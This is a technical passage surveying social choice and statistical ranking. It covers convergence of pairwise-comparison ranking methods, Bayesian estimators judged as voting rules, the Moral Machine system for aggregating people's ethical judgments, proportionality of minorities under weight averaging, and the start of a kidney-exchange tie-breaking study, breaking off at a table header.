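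The 6–4, 6–4, 9–1 example satisfies weak transitivity but violates strong transitivity, because alternative a beats b, yet b does better than a against c. The row totals are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for a and 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for b, so the row-total condition fails. If b had beaten c only 7–3, b's total would be 1.1 and the condition would hold.

Rajkumar and Agarwal prove that a matrix version of the Borda count and Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood both converge to the optimal ranking under the row-total condition. Matrix Borda ranks by row totals, so its convergence follows directly from the condition. They call the maximum likelihood result more surprising because the Bradley–Terry model may be false. But their version weights every pair equally, however often it was compared, and on balanced data the maximum likelihood fit also ranks by total wins.

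Equal weighting also explains why their positive result does not contradict the theorem of Duchi and colleagues. In the example with results 20–0, 70–30 and 4–0, the win shares sum to 1.7 for a, 1.0 for b and 0.3 for c. Maximizing a likelihood that weights pairs equally therefore gives the order a, b, c, while maximizing the ordinary likelihood gives a, c, b. Whether the same model recovers the majority order can thus depend on how often each pair is compared.

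For two other methods, Rajkumar and Agarwal prove convergence only under the Bradley–Terry model. One is a version of least squares that fits utility gaps to the log odds for each pair. The other, introduced in *Rank Centrality* (2012), ranks alternatives by a random walk. The walk moves from x to y at a rate proportional to the share of comparisons in which y beat x, and an alternative's score is the fraction of time the walk spends there.

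Under the Bradley–Terry model with strengths πx, these fractions are proportional to the strengths. The flow from x to y is then πx times πy/(πx + πy), which equals the flow from y to x, so the walk is in balance. When every pair meets equally often, the walk has the same equations as the fair bets method from the tournament literature. Rank centrality therefore ties a and b on the 6–4, 6–4, 9–1 example, like fair bets.

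Outside the Bradley–Terry model, rank centrality can fail where Borda succeeds. Suppose a beats b 95–5, a beats c 86–14, and b beats c 55–45. The row totals, 1.81, 0.60 and 0.59, are in the majority order. The walk nevertheless spends about one and a half times as much time at c as at b, because it is at a most of the time and moves from there to c far more often than to b.

The last method in the comparison is Rajkumar and Agarwal's own. It uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can. For each pair of alternatives, the SVM is given the difference between their rows in the table of win shares, labelled with the majority winner. It learns a weight wk for wins over each opponent k, and the method ranks alternatives by Σ wk P(x,k). This recovers the majority order under the generalised low-noise condition, which requires only that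 some set of weights puts the majority winner of every pair ahead. With equal weights, this becomes the row-total condition. In the running example, counting only wins over b and c works, with totals of 1.2 for a, 0.9 for b and 0.1 for c.

| Method | Condition under which convergence is proved | Order when results are 6–4, 6–4, 9–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank centrality | Bradley–Terry model | a and b tied, then c |
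| Least squares on log-odds | Bradley–Terry model | b, a, c |
| Matrix Borda | Low noise (row totals) | b, a, c |
| Bradley–Terry likelihood, pairs weighted equally | Low noise (row totals) | b, a, c |
| SVM method | Generalised low noise | a, b, c |

Rajkumar and Agarwal give bounds on the number of comparisons each method needs to recover the exact ranking, and report that their experiments agree with the theory. Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, states that the SVM method recovers the optimal ranking for all acyclic preferences and that none of the popular methods does.

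Suitable weights always exist if the table has zeros on its diagonal. If no weights could produce a given order, then by linear algebra there would be numbers ux, not all zero, that sum to zero and satisfy Σ ux P(x,k) = 0 for every k. Multiplying each equation by uk and adding them up gives zero for the sum of the products ux uk over all pairs, since P(x,k) + P(k,x) = 1. The square of the sum of the u's is also zero, and it equals the sum of their squares plus twice the sum of those products. The squares must therefore sum to zero, which is impossible because the u's are not all zero.

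The argument applies to any order, including a wrong one. Training on the majority verdicts steers the SVM towards the majority order. The SVM's scores are hard to interpret as utilities. In the running example, the widest-margin weights are about −1.2 for wins over a, 1.5 for wins over b and 1.3 for wins over c. A method can therefore recover the majority order and still lower an alternative's score for beating the strongest one, a.

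All these results assume that every pair can be sampled, which is impractical with many alternatives. Rajkumar developed a method that, for n alternatives, compares only on the order of n log n pairs, each about log n times. It fills in the missing comparisons by assuming that the matrix of win probabilities, suitably transformed, has low rank, as it does in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

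### Winners when majorities form a cycle

Unlimited data do not remove a cycle if the probabilities themselves contain one. Makhijani and Ugander use Efron's dice as an example. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has only 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3.

When the majorities form a cycle, no ranking can match them all, but some alternatives may still have a good claim to the top places. Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues (2015), in *Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences*, take their standards from tournament solutions, the rules social choice theorists use to pick a set of winners from pairwise majorities. An alternative that beats every other, called a Condorcet winner, should come first. More generally, members of the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat every alternative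 outside it, should rank above the rest. The Copeland set contains the alternatives with the most pairwise victories. *Dueling Bandits*, a study of algorithms that choose which pair to compare next, points out that these sets always exist, while a Condorcet winner may not.

Rajkumar and colleagues show that existing methods can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Suppose d beats each of a, b and c by 51–49, while a beats b 90–10, b beats c 60–40 and c beats a 60–40. Then d is the Condorcet winner, and a, b and c form a cycle. But a has 179 wins and d has 153, so matrix Borda and the Bradley–Terry likelihood rank a first. Rank centrality does too, because its random walk spends about 32 per cent of the time at a and 26 per cent at d.

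The repairs in Rajkumar's thesis are matrix Copeland, unweighted Markov and parametric Markov. Matrix Copeland counts how many opponents each alternative beats by a majority, which gives d three and the others one each. Unweighted Markov runs a random walk using only the majority results, much like the majority walk of Dwork and colleagues, so the walk never leaves d once it gets there. Given enough comparisons, all three provably rank the winners first under several tournament solutions. Matrix Copeland and parametric Markov also recover the optimal ranking for certain classes of acyclic preferences.

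Methods that ignore margins are less reliable when data are limited, because they must identify the majority winner even in close pairs. With 100 comparisons per pair, d would win a majority against all three opponents in only about 16 per cent of samples; with 10,000, it would do so in 93 per cent. Borda and Bradley–Terry need far fewer comparisons to produce a stable order, but in this example that order ranks a above d.

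## Statistical estimators judged as voting rules, 2012–2016

Rajkumar and Agarwal tested whether ranking methods find the right order given enough data. Other researchers in the same years treated estimators designed for accuracy as voting rules and checked which voting axioms they satisfy. These studies use full rankings, one per voter, and their main results concern the choice of a winner. Noothigattu and colleagues credit a 2014 paper with bringing the statistical and axiomatic approaches together.

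### Noise models for rankings

Conitzer and Sandholm had worked in the opposite direction, starting from a familiar voting rule and looking for a noise model that makes it the maximum likelihood estimator. In the model they found for scoring rules, when w is the best alternative, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points the ballot gives w. Multiplying over all ballots gives a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to w's total, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the alternative with the most points. With Borda's points, a ballot becomes twice as likely for each place higher it ranks w.

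Many other rules have no such model. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that, by Young's 1975 theorem, scoring rules are the only maximum likelihood estimators of a winner that are continuous and treat the alternatives alike. Continuity means roughly that enough copies of one electorate outweigh any other group of voters. No scoring rule always elects a Condorcet winner, so none of these estimators does either.

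In 2012 Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted random utility models to full rankings. These models assume that each voter ranks the alternatives by their utilities plus random noise. With Gumbel noise, the model is Plackett–Luce, the ranking version of Bradley–Terry, and the probability of a ranking has a simple formula. With normal noise, that probability is an integral with no known closed form, so they alternated between simulating the noisy utilities and updating the estimates. On samples of 50 rankings from a sushi survey and from a public election, the normal model predicted unseen votes better than Plackett–Luce. They compared the models only on fit and tested no axioms.

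### Choosing the alternative most likely to be best

The axioms came in with Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*. One of their examples is a group of friends voting on a restaurant, who want to find a good restaurant but also want a good voting rule. Their framework combines a model of how votes depend on a hidden truth θ with a loss L(θ, d) for making decision d when the truth is θ. The Bayesian risk of a decision is its expected loss given the votes:

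risk(d) = Σ Pr(θ | votes) L(θ, d)

The sum is over all possible truths, to which the estimators below assign equal prior probability. A Bayesian estimator makes the decision with the lowest risk. If the decision is a guess at θ and every wrong guess has a loss of 1, this is the maximum likelihood estimate. Azari Soufiani and colleagues instead have the estimator choose an alternative, with a loss of 0 if it is the best and 1 otherwise. The estimator then picks the alternative most likely to be best, as Young proposed in 1988.

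They apply this loss to two noise models. In the Mallows model the truth is a ranking, and each pair that a vote orders differently from the truth multiplies the vote's probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1. Such votes arise if each voter judges every pair independently, is right with probability p, and starts again whenever the answers form a cycle. In that case φ = (1 − p)/p, so a φ near 1 means very noisy votes. The probability that a is best is proportional to

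Σ φ^(number of disagreements between the votes and the ranking)

summed over all rankings that put a first. Finding the winner this way is NP-hard.

In what they call the Condorcet model, the truth itself may contain cycles. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* (2014), found the same estimator independently, and argue that cycles can arise when alternatives differ on several criteria. Let w(a,x) be the number of votes for a over x minus the number for x over a. The probability that a truly beats every other alternative is

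Π 1/(1 + φ^w(a,x))

where the product runs over the other alternatives x. The formula treats the comparisons within a vote as independent, so in Elkind and Shah's version even a single vote may contain a cycle. This estimator is quick to compute.

### Axioms met and failed

Azari Soufiani and colleagues compare the two estimators with Kemeny's rule, where the winner is the top alternative in Kemeny's ranking. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who cast which vote, and neutrality means that the names of the alternatives don't matter. Monotonicity here means that a winner still wins after some voters move it up in their rankings. The majority criterion requires an alternative that more than half the voters rank first to be the only winner, and the Condorcet criterion requires the same of a Condorcet winner. Consistency requires that if two groups of voters have winners in common, exactly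 those alternatives win when the groups merge.

| Condition | Kemeny's rule | Mallows estimator | Condorcet-model estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutrality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority criterion | Yes | Not for every φ | Not for every φ |
| Condorcet criterion | Yes | Not for every φ | Not for every φ |
| Consistency | No | No | No |

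Monotonicity is easy to prove for the Mallows estimator. Moving alternative *a* up one place in one vote removes one disagreement with every ranking that puts *a* first, and at most one with any other ranking. The total weight of the rankings that put *a* first therefore grows by a factor of 1/φ, and no other alternative's total grows by more.

Eight voters are enough to show the failure on majorities, in a small case of the construction that Azari Soufiani and colleagues use. Five voters rank the alternatives a, b, c and three rank them b, c, a. Alternative a is the first choice of a majority and beats both b and c by 5–3, while b beats c by 8–0. With φ = 0.9, the Mallows model gives these probabilities:

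| True ranking | Disagreements with the votes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6 | 28.3% |
| b, a, c | 8 | 23.0% |
| b, c, a | 10 | 18.6% |
| a, c, b | 14 | 12.2% |
| c, a, b | 16 | 9.9% |
| c, b, a | 18 | 8.0% |

The most probable ranking puts a first, and Kemeny's rule elects a. But b comes first with probability 41.6 per cent and a with only 40.5 per cent, so the estimator elects b. This is because both rankings with b first are plausible, whereas one of the two with a first, a, c, b, contradicts the unanimous preference for b over c. The Condorcet-model estimator also elects b, by 31.3 per cent to 30.5, with a 24.7 per cent chance that no alternative is truly best. Noothigattu and colleagues describe these estimators as maximum likelihood estimators, but in this example the alternative most likely to be best is not the top of the most probable ranking.

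The value of φ determines how much weight the size of a majority carries. Elkind and Shah show that, for a fixed number of votes, both estimators always elect a Borda winner when φ is close enough to 1. In the example, b has 11 Borda points and a has 10. When φ is close to 0, the Mallows estimator elects a Kemeny winner, and the Condorcet-model estimator follows a rule of the economist Nicolaus Tideman, which elects the alternative whose defeats have the smallest total margin. Kemeny's rule and Tideman's rule both elect a Condorcet winner if there is one.

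Consistency fails for a different reason. Suppose that in one group of voters, a beats c and d by equal margins, b beats c by twice that margin, and all other pairs tie. Both estimators elect a, because two moderate wins raise the probability of being best more than one large win and a tie do. A second group is the same except that b's large win is over d, so a wins again. When the groups are merged, a and b have identical records and tie, but consistency requires a to win alone. The multiplication argument for maximum likelihood does not apply because the votes also depend on the rest of the hidden truth, so they are not independent given the winner alone.

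### When the majority's choice is safe

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that the Mallows estimator can violate the Condorcet criterion if φ is above 1/√2, about 0.71, and left smaller values open. Xia, in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules* (2016), settled the question and pointed out that the 2014 paper had printed the inequality the wrong way round. With m alternatives, the estimator satisfies the criterion exactly when

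φ + φ² + … + φ^(m−1) ≤ 1

Suppose a beats every other alternative by a single vote, while large majorities fix the order of the rest, with b at the top. Only one ranking with a first is then plausible. If b is first, a can take any of the m − 1 places below it, and each further place down adds one disagreement. If the ranking with a first has weight 1, the rankings with b first have weights φ, φ² and so on, which can sum to more than 1.

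The limit on φ is about 0.62 for three alternatives and falls towards 0.5 as their number grows. A φ of 0.5 corresponds to voters who judge a pair correctly two-thirds of the time, so the estimator always elects a Condorcet winner if voters are at least that reliable. For the Condorcet-model estimator, the product formula gives the condition φ(1 + φ)^(m−2) ≤ 1, which also limits φ to about 0.62 for three alternatives, but to only about 0.21 for ten.

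Violations also require narrow majorities. By Xia's argument, the Mallows estimator selects a Condorcet winner that wins every pairing by at least w votes if φ^w ≤ 1/2. With φ = 0.9, a margin of seven votes is enough, whatever the size of the electorate. If ten times as many people vote in the same proportions in the eight-voter example, a becomes about seven times as likely as b to be best. The Mallows estimator's departures from the majority therefore disappear if the majorities grow with the electorate, unlike those of the Bradley–Terry fit.

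When votes come from the Mallows model, both estimators and Kemeny's rule elect the true best alternative with probability approaching 1 as the number of voters grows. When votes come from the Condorcet model, the Mallows estimator still agrees with Kemeny's rule in the limit, but the Condorcet-model estimator may not. Azari Soufiani and colleagues simulated elections with 100 to 2,000 voters and five alternatives arranged in a circle, each truly better than the next two. A close approximation to the Condorcet-model estimator disagreed with Kemeny's rule in about 30 per cent of elections for φ = 0.1 and 0.5, and in about 10 per cent for φ = 0.9. The disagreements do not show that either rule is more accurate, because no alternative in the circle beats all the others and every choice has the same loss.

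### Neutrality and the strict Condorcet criterion

Xia also asked which axioms Bayesian estimators can satisfy in general. One motive was that IMDb uses a Bayesian estimator to rank its top 250 films, and some users have called the results unfair.

A framework is neutral if renaming the alternatives consistently in the truth, the votes and the decision changes neither the probabilities nor the losses. Every neutral framework gives a neutral estimator. Conversely, every neutral Bayesian estimator comes from some neutral framework, even if its original framework was not neutral. The proof of the converse makes one copy of each possible truth for every way of renaming the alternatives. A designer who wants a neutral Bayesian estimator can therefore consider only neutral frameworks without excluding any such estimator.

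Xia proves that if renaming can also turn any possible truth into any other, the estimator is minimax, meaning that no rule has a lower worst-case expected loss. The Mallows model meets this requirement because renaming can turn any ranking into any other. The Condorcet model does not meet it with three or more alternatives, although Xia lists it as doing so, because no renaming turns a cycle into a ranking.

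Xia proves that no Bayesian estimator satisfies the strict Condorcet criterion, which requires a rule to select all weak Condorcet winners and nothing else whenever any exist. A weak Condorcet winner is an alternative that loses no pairwise vote, though it may tie some. The theorem assumes finitely many possible truths, all equally likely beforehand. It also needs at least three alternatives, because with two the Mallows estimator is majority rule, which satisfies the criterion.

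The key step is to show that, under an estimator satisfying the criterion, any two alternatives that tie in their pairwise vote have equal expected losses. If a and b are both weak Condorcet winners, they must win jointly, so their expected losses are equal however many times the votes are duplicated. Duplication shifts probability towards the truths that fit the votes best, so the losses can stay equal only if a and b have the same total loss within each group of truths that fit equally well. Xia then pairs each voter who prefers a with one who prefers b, which extends the result to any votes in which a and b tie.

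A contradiction then arises when one of two voters ranks the alternatives a, c, b and the other ranks them b, a, c. Since a ties with b and b ties with c, all three have the same expected loss, so the estimator must select all of them. But a beats c by 2–0, so the criterion allows only a and b.

The theorem depends on ties, because with an odd number of voters no pair can tie and the strict criterion reduces to the ordinary one, which some Bayesian estimators satisfy. Whether an estimator satisfies it can depend on the loss as well as the noise model. In the Condorcet model, Xia replaces the all-or-nothing loss with the number of alternatives truly better than the one chosen. The resulting estimator is quick to compute and satisfies the ordinary criterion exactly when φ ≤ 1/(m − 1). In another of Xia's models, the truth is a single strongest comparison, such as b over c. If the loss penalizes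 only the choice of c, the estimator satisfies the criterion under the same limit on φ, but if it penalizes every choice except b, the estimator violates the criterion for every φ.

### Separate comparisons and utilities

All these theorems assume that every voter ranks every alternative, so the data are balanced, with one comparison per voter for every pair. People who answer separate questions may compare some pairs often and others never, and the theorems do not cover that case.

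The estimators also return winners, not utilities. Their monotonicity guarantees that a winner still wins when voters rank it higher, but does not determine whether an extra vote for a over b should widen a's lead over c. Azari Soufiani and colleagues suggested random utility models for future work. Xia's proof for the strict criterion does not extend directly to these models, because it needs finitely many possible truths and utilities vary continuously. Noothigattu and colleagues studied separate comparisons and utility models together in 2020.

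## The Moral Machine voting system, 2017–2018

Three years before the 2020 theorems, Ritesh Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia worked with five others on a system that makes moral decisions by fitting utility models to people's comparisons. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) considers a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and that will kill someone whatever it does. Ethicists have not agreed on principles for such cases, so the paper proposes to learn what people would choose and aggregate their views. The car would use the result only if there were no technical solution and the law did not determine what it should do.

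The comparisons come from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers built to study how people judge these dilemmas. A session presents 13 cases, and the user picks one of two outcomes in each. The dataset contains 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of about 14 each.

Each alternative is an outcome described by 23 features. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many belong to each of 20 character types, from pregnant women to dogs. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this list is contentious. It lets gender and profession count in decisions about who dies, and it leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm.

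### Four steps from comparisons to a decision

The system collects comparisons, fits a model to each person, merges the models into one, and applies a voting rule to the merged model whenever a decision comes up.

A car may face outcomes that nobody has ever compared, so the models cannot simply store one utility per alternative. Instead, person i has a weight for each feature, and the utility of alternative x is the weighted sum wi·x. With Thurstone–Mosteller noise, the person chooses x over z with probability

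Pr(x≻z) = F(wi·(x − z))

where F is the normal distribution function. If a girl's death has weight −1.0 and a man's −0.6, the person spares the girl with probability F(0.4), about 66 per cent. Maximum likelihood estimates the weights from that person's answers alone. The loss is convex, which makes it practical to fit 1.3 million separate models.

Running a million individual models would take too long in an emergency, so the third step replaces them with a single Thurstone–Mosteller model whose weights w̄ are the average of everybody's. Ideally, the merged model would reproduce the average of the rankings that the individual models predict. Noothigattu and colleagues know of no straightforward way to achieve this, so they match utilities instead. They prove that, for every alternative, the average weights give the utility distribution closest to the average of the individual utilities, among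 normal distributions with the same fixed variance. Because only the mean can adjust, the merged model does not represent how much people differ.

The merged model gives a probability to every ranking of the available alternatives, and the voting rule treats each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking. Computing every probability would be slow, and different voting rules might elect different winners. The paper's main theorem solves both problems.

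### Why the voting rules agree

The theorem depends on a relation called swap-dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates b if every ranking with a above b has at least as much support as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. The theorem also covers Gumbel noise, for which the probabilities are easy to calculate. If the strengths of a, b and c are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, an electorate of 60 divides as follows:

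| Ranking | Voters | With a and b exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20 | b, a, c | 15 |
| a, c, b | 10 | b, c, a | 5 |
| c, a, b | 6 | c, b, a | 4 |

The left-hand number is larger in every row, so a swap-dominates b. This always happens when a has the higher average utility. If u is larger than v, then with normal noise, the outcome in which a's perceived utility is u and b's is v is e^(2(u − v)(μa − μb)) times as probable as the reverse, where μa and μb are the averages. Adding up all such outcomes gives each ranking with a above b at least as much weight as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

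Suppose that an anonymous, neutral and monotonic voting rule elects b but not a in the table. Monotonicity now also requires that moving a winner up does not turn any loser into a winner. The left-hand rankings have 5, 5 and 2 more voters than their counterparts. If these 12 voters move b up to directly below a, then b still wins and a still loses, by monotonicity. If they then move a down to b's original place, a still loses, because a loser cannot start winning by falling.

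The two columns of numbers have now swapped, so the electorate is the original one with the names a and b exchanged. A neutral rule that elected b before must now elect a, which is a contradiction. Any such rule that elects b must also elect a.

The alternative with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others, so any rule that meets the three conditions must elect it. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet these conditions, so the car can choose the alternative with the largest w̄·x without running a vote. The theorem guarantees only that this alternative is among the winners, since a rule that always declares every alternative tied also meets the conditions.

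### Stability

A system that faces many sets of options should not change its choice because an option it would have rejected is missing. Stability requires that when some alternatives drop out and at least one winner remains, the rule elects exactly the remaining winners.

Borda and Copeland lack this property in general. In an example from the paper, half the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. One voter from each half together give x 6 Borda points and y 5, so x wins. If u and v drop out, x gets 2 points and y gets 3, so y wins. Copeland's rule also switches from x to y, because x's only majority wins were over u and v, while y still beats w.

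In the merged model, both rules elect exactly the alternatives with the largest w̄·x. This number depends only on an alternative's own features, so removing other alternatives cannot change it. Condorcet's complaint that a third candidate can affect how Borda orders two others therefore does not apply.

The proof requires that a rule never elect a strictly swap-dominated alternative, but plurality sometimes elects one. If 35 voters rank a > b > c, 35 rank b > a > c, and 10 each rank c > a > b, a > c > b, and b > c > a, then a swap-dominates b, but the two tie under plurality with 45 first places each. Without c, a wins by 55 to 45. Neither of the two noise models can produce this electorate, but some other models that meet the main theorem's conditions can.

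### What averaging settles before the vote

In the electorate that the merged model generates, everyone has the same average utilities and people differ only through random noise. Real disagreement often has more structure. In the earlier example of ten people with fixed opinions, six hold the ranking a > b > c, three hold b > c > a, and one holds c > b > a. Plurality and Copeland elect a, and Borda elects b. Neither a nor b swap-dominates the other, since six people hold a > b > c and nobody holds b > a > c, which favors a, but three hold b > c > a and nobody holds a > c > b, which favors b.

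Suppose each person's utilities are 1 for their top alternative, 0 for the next and −1 for the last. The average utilities are then 0.2 for a, 0.3 for b and −0.5 for c. In an electorate generated from these averages, plurality, Copeland and Borda all elect b. The rules now agree because averaging has already put b first and discarded the pattern of opinion that had made them disagree.

Averaging is equivalent to the Borda count when utilities are evenly spaced, but in general it also reflects the strength of preferences. Suppose two people prefer a to b by a utility gap of 1 and a third prefers b by a gap of 3. The average gap favours b by a third of a point, so b wins under every rule in the merged model. The individual models, however, predict that the first two people would each choose a 84 per cent of the time and the third almost never, so a would receive 56 per cent of the votes.

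*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) uses weaker forms of dominance to extend the agreement to Kemeny's rule and several others. On unrestricted data, many of these rules can elect b and reject a even though a does at least as well as b in a majority vote. The rules agree when the rankings come from a single suitable noise model, and Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that a designer could then cite the properties of all the rules to justify a decision. But the agreement comes from the model, so the justification applies to actual people only as far as the model represents them.

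### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested separately how well they could fit individual models and how well averaging those models worked. To test the fitting, they simulated 20 voters with known weights on ten features and generated comparisons from those weights. They then used the Borda rule to choose among five alternatives, once with the true weights and once with the fitted ones. The winners matched in 84.3 per cent of cases when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and in 92.4 per cent when each had made 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6 and 88.2 per cent.

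Moral Machine users made about 14 comparisons each for 23 features, so their models are probably less accurate than any of these. A larger electorate helps, and with 40 simulated voters and ten features, 30 comparisons were enough for 89.3 per cent accuracy. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few and that some users may have been poorly informed or hasty, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out. Averaging over a million people does cancel independent errors, but not errors that many users share. Kim and colleagues later improved predictions on the same dataset by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to fit the other models.

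Short records also affect how much influence each person has. If someone's 14 comparisons are linearly independent, some set of weights reproduces every answer, and the likelihood has no maximum, as with an unbeaten player in a tournament. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, avoids this in a similar model by penalizing large weights, and notes that the length of the weight vector measures how consistently a person chooses. In a plain average, longer vectors have more influence. A person's influence can therefore depend on their consistency and on the rule that keeps the weights finite, and neither is an obvious basis for moral authority.

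Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging on the real data. They repeatedly drew a user at random and a ranking from that user's fitted model, then applied Borda to the rankings. Across 3,000 test cases, the merged model chose the same winner as Borda 98.2 per cent of the time with two alternatives and 95.1 per cent with ten.

Both sides of this comparison use the same fitted models, so the figures show only that averaging seldom changes the winner Borda would pick from those models. They do not show whether the models predict people's choices correctly, because nobody knows which alternative the 1.3 million users would have elected. They also do not measure how often applying Copeland or plurality to the individual models would produce a different winner from the averaged model.

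*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) compares models that fill in missing votes on online consultation platforms, using a million votes from more than 90,000 participants. Models that predicted individual votes with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of consensus and conflict.

The high agreement may partly reflect how similar the users' models are. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, examined 137 weight vectors learned from Moral Machine data and found an average angle of 21 degrees between them and a maximum of 54. If the difference between two alternatives is equally likely to point in any direction, two people whose vectors are φ degrees apart agree on a share 1 − φ/180 of pairs. They therefore agree on 88 per cent of pairs at the average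 angle and 70 per cent at the maximum. When voters are this similar, almost any reasonable method will usually elect the same winner.

### Minorities and strategic answers

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does when people disagree more. Their model has two groups, each with a single weight vector of length 1, and they count only the pairs on which the groups disagree. If the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population and everyone reports truthfully, the results depend on the angle between the two vectors:

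| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 0% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. Averaging still gives the minority more than a separate majority vote on each pair, which would give it nothing at any angle. The objection to averaging is therefore strongest for those who think that a group's influence over a long series of decisions should match its size.

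The assumption of equal lengths also matters because, in the original design, a 30 per cent minority would outweigh the majority if its vectors were three times as long. If the two groups' vectors also pointed in exactly opposite directions, the minority would win every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues then let the groups misreport their weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that returns the average to the majority's true direction. If the minority's share of the population is α, it can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), or about 25 degrees for a share of 30 per cent. With that share, the minority's equilibrium report is at right angles to the majority's true vector. The majority shifts its own report 25 degrees the other way, so the average points in its true direction and it wins every dispute. If the groups are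 more than about 155 degrees apart, no such equilibrium exists, and each side keeps wanting to change its report.

These results hold only if people know the group sizes and the direction of the average, and report weights directly. Moral Machine users answered a few dilemmas for a proof of concept, so they had little reason to answer strategically. They would have had more reason to do so if their answers had governed real cars.

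The alternatives that Feffer and colleagues discuss have their own drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is truthful. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person is proportional in expectation and also removes that incentive, but leaves a grave decision to chance.

### Proportional alternatives

Baharav and colleagues show that a single set of weights can do better than the ordinary average. Their angular mean minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors, whereas the ordinary average minimises squared distances. With two groups, it divides the angle between them in proportion to their sizes, so a 30 per cent minority wins 30 per cent of disputes at every angle in the table. For any number of groups, they prove that if the alternatives are spread evenly in all directions,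 a group with share α agrees with the resulting rankings on at least a share α of all pairs in the long run.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it also counts pairs on which everyone agrees. At an angle of 90 degrees, the minority agrees with the majority on half of all pairs, so a rule that always followed the majority would satisfy the guarantee. It also gives a lone dissenter little protection. On the original Moral Machine data, all the methods that Baharav and colleagues compared performed similarly, and the worst-off of the 137 voters agreed with about 81 per cent of the pairwise results. When they kept only two features, chosen to maximise the variation in disagreement, the worst-off voter's agreement fell to about 0.3 per cent under the ordinary average and 1.4 per cent under the angular mean. The angular mean still met its guarantee, which for one voter in 137 is only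 0.7 per cent.

Methods that use a new vote for each set of alternatives did better. Borda gave the worst-off voter about 3 per cent. A proportional version of Borda, which fills the ranking one place at a time and reduces the weight of voters whose preferences have already had an effect, gave 22 per cent.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, also keep separate models and vote with them. They consider 13 comparisons too few for an accurate model of one person, so they fit one model for each of 197 countries. They require that if α per cent of voters have an option they all approve in every decision, that group should get its way in at least about α per cent of decisions. One of their rules gives each voter a budget and charges those who approve the chosen option, so voters who keep winning run out of money.

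Chandak and colleagues had the country models vote on 100 decisions with 100 alternatives each, chosen to provoke disagreement because random alternatives produced very similar preferences. They compared the results with a single model fitted to an equal number of answers from every country. The single model made the same choice as approval voting, which elects the alternative with the most approvals, in 84 per cent of rounds. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction more equally, so equal amounts of training data did not give the countries proportional influence. This result is only indirect evidence about the system of Noothigattu and colleagues, which averages individual weights instead of fitting one model to pooled answers. However, no proportional rule can remove every incentive to vote strategically.

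If the models stay separate, the choice of voting rule matters again. In a simulation by Freedman, jurors voted on three questions under plurality, Borda, Copeland and instant runoff. The four rules elected the same answer in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from a single historical period, but on only one of three questions when they came from three different centuries. With so few questions and invented jurors, these results can't serve as an estimate, but they are consistent with the idea that similarity among voters makes the rules agree.

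Noothigattu and colleagues had suggested summarising the population as a mixture of a few models instead of one. This compromise would preserve some of the disagreement, but their theorem would no longer apply, and they left open how to build the mixture and how to vote with it. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies a similar problem for the reward functions of language models and proposes three axioms for how a small set of functions should represent a population proportionally.

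## Kidneys and donated food, 2018–2020: pooled fits, individual fits and the case against majority consistency

The Moral Machine system fitted a model to each person and then averaged the models. In the same years, a project on kidney transplants fitted a single model to everybody's answers, while one on food donations kept each person's model and used its predictions as votes. The food donation project led to an argument that a voting rule should not satisfy PMC when the votes are predictions.

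### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing but incompatible donor. A kidney exchange finds groups of such patient–donor pairs who can trade donors. Its algorithm maximizes the number of transplants, but several solutions may reach the same maximum. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020, first presented in 2018), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues break these ties with weights learned from people's moral judgments.

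Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which patient attributes ought to count. The most common answers were age, health behaviour such as diet or drug use, and general health. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably made it more popular. Two values for each of these three attributes give eight patient profiles. Another 289 workers each compared all 28 possible pairs of profiles, producing 8,092 comparisons. The researchers then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers. In the table, the score is the strength π = e^β, with the top profile fixed at 1.

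| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Score |
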